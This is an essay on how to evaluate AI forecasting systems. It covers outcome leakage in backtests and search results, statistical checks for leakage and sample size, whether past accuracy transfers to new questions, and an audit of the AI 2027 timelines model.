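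The safest rule is to use only questions whose outcomes became known after the model's release. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that the release date is a firm limit only for models with downloadable weights, because a company can change a model it runs on its own servers. The rule also leaves the fewest usable questions for the newest models, which are usually the best. As a compromise, Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff.

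A tester can check for memorized outcomes by turning off web search. Wang and colleagues did this because most of their models came out after 1 July. The best Brier score was 0.20. Always forecasting 62%, the share of questions that resolved yes, would have scored 0.24, so the models had clearly not memorized most of the answers. A small amount of leakage could still go undetected in such a score. Events that nobody could have predicted provide a clearer test, because any success on them must come from leakage. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* develops tests based on this principle and reports leakage when models predicted election winners from the candidates' biographies.

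### Asking the model to ignore what it knows

Testers could use decades of old questions if an instruction could stop a model from using what it learned about their outcomes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, instructing the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before any of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the rest resolved after all of them. Without the instruction, the models did far better on the older questions. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage. Human forecasters did about equally well on the two sets, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so difficulty explains little of the remaining advantage.

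Models trained to reason at length were worse at excluding information about later events from their forecasts. Their remaining advantage on the older questions was 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other models. When Li and colleagues asked all the models to explain their forecasts, over 98% of the explanations didn't mention later events, yet the advantage persisted. A recipient therefore can't rule out leakage by reading the explanations.

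*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that such instructions work when a question asks directly for a later fact, but much less well when the fact is only causally related to the question, as is often the case in forecasting. For example, a model may not reveal who won an election but still give a high probability to a law that only the winner would have signed.

Further training may work better. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) trained two small models to recognise later information in an answer, which reduced leakage by about 40 percentage points. But the recipient usually cannot retrain the system she wants to test, and retraining would make it a slightly different system.

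### Selecting questions that don't reveal their answers

In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Suppose a tester in 2025 includes this question in a set of old questions that have resolved. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved as no. A system that has the date of the test can infer this without any information about her health.

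Paleka and colleagues, who devised this example, found the same flaw in published tests. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another gave away their answers in this way. One such question was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Testers can avoid the flaw by using only questions whose deadlines have passed, so that either answer could have been in the dataset, but they then have to discard many long-range questions.

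Questions written from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers rarely report what did not happen. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Paleka and colleagues found that even simple classifiers could use shortcuts in the questions to correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the same dataset.

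Wang and colleagues took many of their questions from calendars of scheduled announcements and set the thresholds by fixed rules. For example, they asked whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%, the first estimate for the previous quarter. Anyone could have written that question on 1 July without knowing the result. But the AI agents that wrote some of the other questions could see the outcomes.

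### Keeping later information out of web searches

Good forecasters do research, so a fair backtest must let the system read about each question. Testers often use a search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 393 resolved Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google, with the filter set to the day the question opened. A language model then graded how much each page revealed about later events. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major leakage, and for 41% at least one revealed the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. The model's grades matched human grades on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

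Later information gets past the filter in several ways. For a question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database that was first published in 2017 but updated until 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar linking to news of a launch in December 2023. Another page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also give away the answer. A timeline of American relations with Iran from 1951 to 2025 mentioned no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

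To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025:

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with major leakage or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |

Google had returned the answer to every one of these questions, and the model in the last row saw only leaky pages. The improvement might be smaller in an ordinary backtest, where the leaks would be mixed with dozens of clean pages. But the clean pages hardly helped, so a tester who saw the score fall from 0.244 to 0.108 would have credited the system's research with a gain that came from leakage.

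Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, made a more realistic comparison. They recorded what four search services returned while questions were still open, then repeated some of the searches for 60 questions after the answers were known. The service Exa returned results that nearly stated the answer for 92% of the questions, even with its date filter on. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 with these results and 0.224 with results that another service, Tavily, had returned before the outcome.

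Leaked information can still influence forecasts on questions that resolved after the training cutoff. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split models' rationales into separate claims and measured how much each claim moved the forecast. On questions later than every model's cutoff, claims with leaked information accounted for 17% to 19% of the total influence when the models used date-filtered search, and less than 1% when they didn't search.

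A subtler leak comes from the order of the search results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got an article about the Electoral College, which formally elects the American president. Few people would have connected that date with the Electoral College before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Screening individual pages can't remove this leak, because later events can affect how an old page is ranked.

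Testers have several alternatives to a date filter, each with a cost.

| Method | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Save web pages while the questions are open | Testers must start before the outcome and guess which pages the system will want |
| Save search results while the questions are open | The system cannot run its own searches |
| Search an archive of pages captured before the forecast date | The archive may lack specialised sites |
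| Have another model screen live web pages | It rejects some legitimate pages and lets some leaks through |
| Ask only about events still in the future | Scores arrive weeks or months later |

FutureSearch saves 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each question, and about 15 million for a set of 1,500 questions. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, today's Google still ranks the pages the system sees. Tao and colleagues avoid this by saving the search results. In their tests, switching search services changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four main models they compared on the same results differed by at most 0.027. A recipient should therefore test a system with the search service it will use in practice, as far as this is possible without leaking the answers.

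Wang and colleagues combined an archive of 20 million news pages with a screened web search. The screening model judged each page's timing without seeing the question or its answer, because a filter that knows the answer may remove an honest forecast for being right. They report that an earlier system did this to a prediction of award nominations. Their screening cost about $1,200 and rejected 16% of pages. The archive could not contain later pages, yet it alone gave about four fifths of the improvement in accuracy that both sources gave together. This suggests that little of the improvement came from leaked answers.

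Murphy combined a date filter, a screening model, limits on data tools and a block on websites that might state the outcome. A different model later flagged only 1.5% of the search results that got through. But the system saw at least one flagged result on 14 of the 76 questions for which it searched the web. The screening model also rejected 30% of the results that the other model considered clean.

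Finally, the tester must decide whether to let the system see human forecasts. A market price from before the forecast date is not leakage, since anyone could have looked it up then. But a system that copies the price will score about as well as the market, even if it has no skill of its own. If the recipient wants forecasts on questions that no market covers, she should hide these prices in the backtest. Wang and colleagues blocked 14 prediction-market sites for this reason.

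### Measuring the leakage that remains

A common check for memorized outcomes is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Suppose its Brier score worsens from 0.15 before the cutoff to 0.20 after. The model may have memorized some of the earlier outcomes, but its training data may also have contained more background on the earlier questions, which is legitimate knowledge.

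Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that scores alone can't show how much of a model's performance on questions from before the cutoff comes from leakage. On those questions, the tester sees only the honest score minus the improvement from leakage (lower scores are better). A recorded 0.15 could be an honest 0.15 with no leakage, or an honest 0.20 with an improvement of 0.05. Testing more questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely, but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because the older questions may have been harder for the model and leakage may have hidden the difference.

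To show that the check gives false alarms, Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorized the outcomes. Four models still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, by as much as 0.061.

The authors also show why a little leakage matters so much. Let the honest forecast be p and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0. Suppose that leakage moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, so that the model states (1 − w)p + wy. Its error shrinks from p − y to (1 − w)(p − y). If the honest Brier score is b, then

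recorded score = (1 − w)² b, and improvement from leakage = w(2 − w) b.

If the honest score is 0.20 and w = 0.5, the recorded score is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, so half of the possible leakage produces three quarters of the possible improvement. With w = 0.3, the recorded score is 0.098, about half the honest score. For example, if a model's honest forecast for an event that happened would have been 55%, a vague memory of the outcome is enough to raise it to 69%, which lowers the score on that question from 0.20 to 0.10. Leakage has little effect on easy questions, where the honest error is already small.

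Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by creating leakage deliberately. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on documents that differed only in whether they stated the outcomes of past questions. One document per question improved the Brier score of the copy trained on the outcomes by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The formula predicted the pattern fairly well but overestimated the improvement on the hardest questions.

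To measure leakage in a real system, the tester needs information from outside the backtest, such as the exact cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually over time, whereas memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff. If the Brier score rises slowly from 0.15 to 0.17 as questions approach the cutoff and then jumps to 0.21 just after it, the 0.04 jump measures the leakage just before the cutoff. This method, called regression discontinuity, gives little information about leakage on much older questions, and an inaccurate cutoff date can make the jump harder to detect.

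The other option, called difference-in-differences, is to compare the tested model with a control model that could not have memorized any of the outcomes. The tester measures how much each model's score worsens from the older to the newer questions. The control's change reflects only differences in the questions and in legitimate knowledge, so subtracting it from the tested model's change leaves the part due to leakage.

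Figures from Li and colleagues illustrate the calculation. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff around the end of that period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204. On later questions that neither could have memorized, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21. DeepSeek's score therefore worsened by 0.094 and GPT-5.1's by 0.006. The difference, 0.088, is the estimated leakage, and adding it to DeepSeek's original 0.136 gives an adjusted score of 0.224.

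This comparison is valid only if the two models' scores would have changed by the same amount without leakage. If the control model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the other model's legitimate use of that knowledge will look like leakage. Zhang and Stadie estimated leakage of 0.055 in a Qwen model when they used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control, but found no significant leakage with the better-matched GPT-5.

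They also found no significant leakage in four other leading models with the GPT-5 control, but these tests could reliably detect only effects above thresholds of 0.046 to 0.098, several times the difference between many competing systems. They found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff when they compared its forecasts with those that related models had made before the outcomes were known. A comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller jump that was not significant, so the evidence of leakage in GPT-5.5 is suggestive but not conclusive.

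### Scoring against a baseline on enough questions

A good baseline is whatever the recipient could use without the system. For the 400 questions in his backtest, Murphy used the market price where there was one and otherwise the historical frequency for similar questions. This baseline had a Brier score of 0.104. Cassi's system scored 0.098 on the same questions, which is not significantly better than the baseline, though far better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Of the four AI systems Murphy compared, only his own beat the baseline significantly overall, with a score of 0.083.

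Murphy analyzed 12 versions of his system and found that differences between questions explained 62% of the variation in scores, while differences between versions explained less than 3%. This is why two forecasters being compared should answer the same questions.

The number of questions needed depends on how much the difference between their scores varies from one question to the next. Let s be the standard deviation of these paired differences and d the gap in Brier score that the tester wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, she needs

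n = (2.8 × s / d)²

questions, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance. With s = 0.1 and d = 0.01, this gives 28² = 784 questions. If the two forecasters answered different questions and each one's scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, she would need almost 6,300 questions for each.

Many backtests are much smaller. Tao and colleagues' test had 144 scored questions, so with the same s it could reliably detect only gaps of 0.023 or more. Three of their four main models scored 0.217, 0.218 and 0.220, which are too close for the test to rank those models reliably.

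The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If 50 questions all depend on who wins an election, they provide much less information than 50 unrelated ones. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster could exploit this by answering every question as if one candidate were certain to win. In a close race, she would have an even chance of an outstanding score, and might rank above a better forecaster who had honestly said 50%.

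Developers can also mislead themselves by testing many variants of a system and reporting the best. Suppose they test 20 variants, none of which is better than the baseline. If the errors in the measured scores are independent and normally distributed, the best variant will look 1.9 standard errors better than it is, on average. With 784 questions and s = 0.1, the standard error is 0.0036, so the best variant will seem to improve the Brier score by about 0.007. The chance that at least one of the 20 will appear significantly better than the baseline is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Variants of one system usually share some of their errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

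The recipient should therefore ask how many variants the developers tried, including prompts and settings they abandoned. Better still, the developers should choose a variant first and then test it once on questions they didn't use to choose it. If they use half of 784 questions for choosing, the smallest gap the final test can reliably detect rises from 0.01 to 0.014, but the result will not be inflated by picking the best of many variants.

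## Deciding whether past accuracy applies to the new question

A clean backtest shows how accurate a system was on one set of questions, most of which resolved within months. People often want forecasts on quite different questions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and put the chance at 7%. Alexander thinks it would be foolish to doubt such systems on next year's elections and wars, but notes that there is less evidence of their accuracy on long-term or very strange events.

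The recipient can compare the new question with the tested ones in six respects.

| Respect | Why a difference weakens the record |
|---|---|
| Time horizon | Small errors in a yearly rate add up, and more unforeseen things can happen |
| Subject | Knowledge that helps with elections may not help with vaccines |
| Base rate | Scores on evenly balanced questions say little about probabilities near 0% or 100% |
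| Selection | Someone who asks about fifty risks and acts on the most alarming answer has probably picked one that is too high |
| Effect of the forecast | A warning of a blackout may lead the grid operator to prevent it |
| Changes since the test | The company may have replaced the model, or the world may no longer follow the old pattern |

If a system correctly gives a 2% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, four or more will still happen about 14% of the time. When events are this rare, a hundred tests therefore can't reliably distinguish a 2% chance from a 4% chance, even though an insurer would have to charge twice as much to cover the second.

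If the forecast may change the outcome, the recipient can ask for a conditional forecast, which assumes a particular response to it. But Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested them about a year ago.

These differences move trust back towards what it would be without any record, rather than to zero. Suppose the recipient would be 90% confident that the system beats her baseline if the record applied to the new question, and 50% confident if she had no record. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the record applies, her confidence should be 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%.

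### Forecasting years ahead

A forecaster can have a good record on short-term questions and still make large errors on long-term ones. Suppose one forecaster thinks that a government has a 0.5% chance of falling each month, and another thinks 1%. They nearly agree about next month, but over ten years their probabilities are 45% and 70%. If the first forecaster is right, the second one's expected Brier score is worse by only 0.000025 on a one-month question, but by 0.06 on a ten-year question. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, a tester would need about 6,200 one-month questions to detect the difference, or about 125 ten-year ones.

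The most direct evidence on human forecasters comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. The experts had predicted which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range. This suggests checking whether a system beats a simple baseline on the same subject a year or two ahead before trusting its ten-year forecasts. But the researchers chose subjects that change slowly, so accuracy may fall sooner on more volatile ones.

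Nobody can run a ten-year backtest on a current language model, because its training data describe the decade it would have to forecast and it can't reliably ignore them. Researchers could train a new model only on text from before 2016, but the backtest would then measure that model's accuracy, not the accuracy of the one the recipient uses. Claude Opus 5.5, whose training data run to June 2026, cannot have a clean ten-year score before mid-2036, when few people are likely to be using it.

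### Moving to an unfamiliar subject

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. The models predicted whether an advance would happen, which of four approaches would achieve it, and when. On events after its training cutoff, GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen. None of the six models exceeded 53% on these yes-or-no questions, and always answering no would have scored 57%. GPT-5.4 also dated the advances 9.5 months too late on average.

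These results are a good reason not to rely on a system's record in geopolitics when asking it about detailed science. They are weaker evidence that models can't foresee scientific progress. GPT-5.4 scored about 50% on yes-or-no questions about events from before its cutoff, hardly better than on later events. Many of the questions whose answer was no altered a detail of a real finding, such as whether a compound prolongs pain relief in mice. Even someone who knows the field would find it hard to tell the real finding from the altered one.

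The models' dates may also be late because the researchers asked only about advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each of 100 advances is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, so she dates each one five years ahead. About 20 will happen in the first two years, after one year on average. A test held then would include only those 20, and her dates would seem four years too late on average even though she was perfectly calibrated.

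A human forecaster's past accuracy can also fail to apply to new questions. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. The essay's technical forecasts about AI mostly held up, but its forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. Nardo argues that politics and the economy will increasingly determine how AI develops, and that a good record of forecasting AI capabilities will therefore be less useful.

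### The forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems

Good forecasters have made their most conspicuous mistakes about AI progress itself. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve another that year. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, solved another of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

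Alexander doesn't give the wording or source of the 5% forecast, and whether it was a mistake could depend on the wording. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave 2% to a similar question with a 2027 deadline. He took "solved" to mean that the Clay Institute had recognised the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution from September 2026 can't meet those terms by the end of 2027, so Mayland's 2% will probably look very accurate. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) confirms that nobody had received the prize money by December. If the 5% forecast used the same terms, it was too high.

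Other forecasts with known wording were also cautious. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, while the median expert and the median superforecaster on FRI's panel each gave about 20%. The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires a solution by an AI working alone, published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

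Suppose the 5% forecast did refer to a correct solution, and a recipient saw an 80% chance that 5% was the right probability and a 20% chance that it should have been 25%. A correct solution was five times as likely on the second view, so learning of one lowers her confidence in the first from 80% to 44%. That is a large change for one event, though it doesn't prove that the forecasters were wrong.

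She should also ask how she heard about this forecast. If 20 unrelated events each have a 5% chance, at least one will happen 64% of the time, and people will write about that one. A fair test includes the forecasts that nobody remembers. For example, on the Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, 73 users gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025, and none appeared.

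### Repeated misses in the same direction

A forecaster whose errors are only bad luck should sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts by himself and others with what happened. FrontierMath tests mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The time horizon is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes people.

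| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
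| Work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were higher than most people's. He also reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

If each forecast in the table were a good median, the outcome would be equally likely to fall above or below it, and five independent outcomes would all fall above their forecasts only one time in 32. But these outcomes are related. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and he often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends. Progress stayed fast, which pushed several results up together. If the five outcomes are equivalent to only two independent ones, the chance of all five falling above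 their forecasts is one in four.

Forecasting errors from other periods are therefore more informative than extra benchmarks from the same period. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021, in which forecasters predicted how AI would score on difficult tests. They underestimated progress in the first contest and again in the follow-up for 2023.

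Some experts told Alexander that there is no problem to explain. Good forecasters can be calibrated over many subjects and still do badly on one. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to fast and slow AI progress. If progress is fast, all her medians will be too low, and we have only one history of AI to judge her by. Not all AI forecasts have been too slow. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisits a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and finds that their overall view of the pace was about right. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

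Some prominent forecasts have also overestimated AI progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares AI's time horizon on work inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, so forecasters may have underestimated how fast test scores would rise while overestimating what AI can do in an office.

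The reply is convincing for a single surprising period, but less so for misses in 2021, 2023 and 2025–26, because forecasters had time to learn from the earlier ones. A recipient should probably expect a general forecaster's numbers for benchmarks and mathematics to be too low, but not make the same correction to forecasts of jobs or growth. She should also give more weight to a forecaster's record on AI than to their record on other subjects. Todd found that AI experts predicted too little progress but were more accurate than superforecasters, whose reputation comes mainly from geopolitics. Checking whether forecasters agreed wouldn't have helped her spot the error, since they may have shared a mistaken assumption.

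### Using questions that resolve early

Someone who receives a five-year forecast from an AI system can get some evidence of its accuracy before the five years are up by asking the same system about related events in the next year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) used a similar check on their own scenario of very rapid AI progress. By early 2026, measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later revised to 75%. At 65%, the leap to superintelligence that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

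Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend deciding in advance which concrete events would force a rethink, such as AI completing multi-week software projects on its own. This prevents people from later picking whichever indicators support the forecast.

In an invented example, a system gives a 60% probability that driverless cars will provide at least a fifth of American ride-hailing trips in 2031, while a simple growth curve gives 20%. The recipient trusts the two equally, so her own forecast is 40%. She gets probabilities from both for three events in 2027 and waits for the outcomes. The last column divides the system's probability for what happened by the growth curve's.

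| Event in 2027 | System | Growth curve | Happened? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of trips passes 3% | 80% | 50% | Yes | 0.80/0.50 = 1.60 |
| Service starts in ten more cities | 70% | 40% | Yes | 0.70/0.40 = 1.75 |
| Congress passes a national safety standard | 60% | 30% | No | 0.40/0.70 = 0.57 |

The ratios multiply to 1.6, so her trust in the system rises from 50% to 62%. The news is also direct evidence about 2031, so she asks for new five-year forecasts. If these are 65% and 25%, her weighted average is about 50%.

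Multiplying the ratios assumes that the events are independent. If starting in ten more cities almost guarantees a 3% share, the second success adds almost no evidence. Leaving it out gives a combined ratio of 0.91 and lowers her trust to 48%, so the apparent support for the system disappears. She can avoid this by asking in advance for the probability of each combination of the three outcomes.

If the system and the baseline give the same forecast for an indicator, its outcome can't help her choose between them, however important the event is. Early indicators may also miss obstacles that arise later. Mayland, who made a similar forecast for FRI, worried that an accident could provoke a regulatory backlash, and this might not happen until driverless cars are common.

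## Auditing the data, code and assumptions behind a forecast

Early indicators take months to arrive. In the meantime, the recipient can check how the forecaster got from the evidence to the number. This is most useful for long-range and unusual questions, where a record on past questions is weak evidence. If the forecast came from explicit calculations, as with an epidemic model or a budget projection, the audit can follow this order:

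1. Get the data, code and settings, including the seed that fixes a simulation's random draws.
2. Rerun the code and see whether it produces the published number.
3. Trace each input to its source, and check that the source supports it and measures the right thing.
4. Test the code on cases with known answers. For example, if sales start at 100 and growth is zero, the forecast should be 100 in every year.
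5. List the assumptions, including the choice of equations, and note who chose each one and why.
6. Vary the assumptions one at a time, then together.
7. Find the ones that change the answer most, and examine the evidence for those more closely.

A forecast is reproducible if someone else can get the same number from the same materials, and robust if the number stays about the same under other reasonable assumptions. Neither property makes the forecast true. A program with a bug can give the same wrong answer every time, and a forecast can be robust only because every version shares a false assumption. A forecast can also turn out to be right despite errors in its calculation.

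### Varying the inputs together

Suppose a company has sales of $100 million, and a forecaster expects them to grow by 20% a year for five years and then stay flat. Her forecast for ten years from now is $249 million. But she thinks growth could also be 10% or 30%, and could last two years or ten. The table shows sales in ten years, in millions of dollars.

| Annual growth | Lasts 2 years | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years |
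|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 121 | 161 | 259 |
| 20% | 144 | 249 | 619 |
| 30% | 169 | 371 | 1,379 |

An auditor who changes one input at a time sees only the middle row and the middle column, where sales range from $144 million to $619 million. She would miss the chance that sales reach $1 billion, which is 11% if all nine combinations are equally likely and 33% if the fastest growth always lasts longest. So she also needs to check whether the inputs are correlated.

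*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is an example from METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. The forecast date depends most on how quickly further software improvements get harder to find and how much AI must improve to automate more of the research. A high value for the first input moves the median date only to 2034, and the second moves it to 2036 only at values near the top of its range. Dates after 2036 generally require high values for both.

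### What an outsider found in the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, came with a forecast of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task that the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of two methods extended the trend in AI's time horizon. With Lifland's inputs, this method gave a median of August 2027 and the other gave December 2028, according to the forecasters' *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected the models to have left things out.

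In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published an audit of the roughly 300 lines of code, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). The most serious objection concerned a curve to which the forecasters had given a probability of about 40%. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, so infinitely many doublings take only

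4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, and the median was 2035. The 10% figure was one of the most influential inputs, but titotal found no explanation for it, and the code used the same figure in every run.

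Auditing a model requires reading its equations as well as changing its inputs. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier test that set the probability of this curve to about zero but missed many of the problems that titotal found.

One of these emerged when titotal ran the model backwards, to years when the answer was known. The model included a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research. When run backwards, the model implied that progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022. The forecaster whose inputs titotal was using had estimated that AI tools sped up progress on algorithms by only 3% to 30%.

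Tracing the inputs also showed that the code for the second method didn't use the curve described in its write-up. The curve was fitted to AI scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, to predict when AI would match the best humans on it. The forecasters had instead entered their own dates. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the fitted curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. The auditor, titotal, at first mistakenly wrote that the write-up left out the forecasters' dates, then found them in a table and apologised.

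Finally, titotal drew six curves, each a defensible fit to the past data. They put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. The choice of curve determined the forecast, and only 11 data points gave little basis for making that choice.

### What the forecasters accepted and disputed

The forecasters traced the implausible speed-up to a bug. In Lifland's version, the multiplier rose from 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of these two values, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. Fixing this bug alone made the median date nine months later.

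They also fixed problems found by a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few they found themselves. Together, the corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. They paid each critic $500. In their first reply, posted under titotal's critique, they had written that the criticisms would not significantly move their overall median. Lifland later added that the criticisms might.

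They also agreed that a graph they had publicised did not come from the model, and later found a separate bug in the model. They dropped RE-Bench from their next model and added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

They rejected the objection to the accelerating curve and argued that they should have given the curve more weight. A time horizon is measured in human working time, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If such an AI arrives at a finite date, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This is a reasonable argument for some accelerating curve, but it doesn't support the 10% figure. Lifland himself judged the curve too aggressive at short time horizons when he checked it against his intuitions.

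They had a better answer to the nanosecond test. They think the doubling time depends on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. The Reddit user's test lowered the starting horizon but left the first doubling at 4.5 months, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each takes 10% less time than the last and the one starting at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after about 160 years.

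### How later versions moved

The forecasters replaced the model around the end of 2025. The new one predicts an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) give these medians:

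| Version | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| First version | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Some of the change in April came from new measurements, which led Kokotajlo to shorten the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by the model Claude Opus 4.6. If the doubling time stays at four months, that judgement alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

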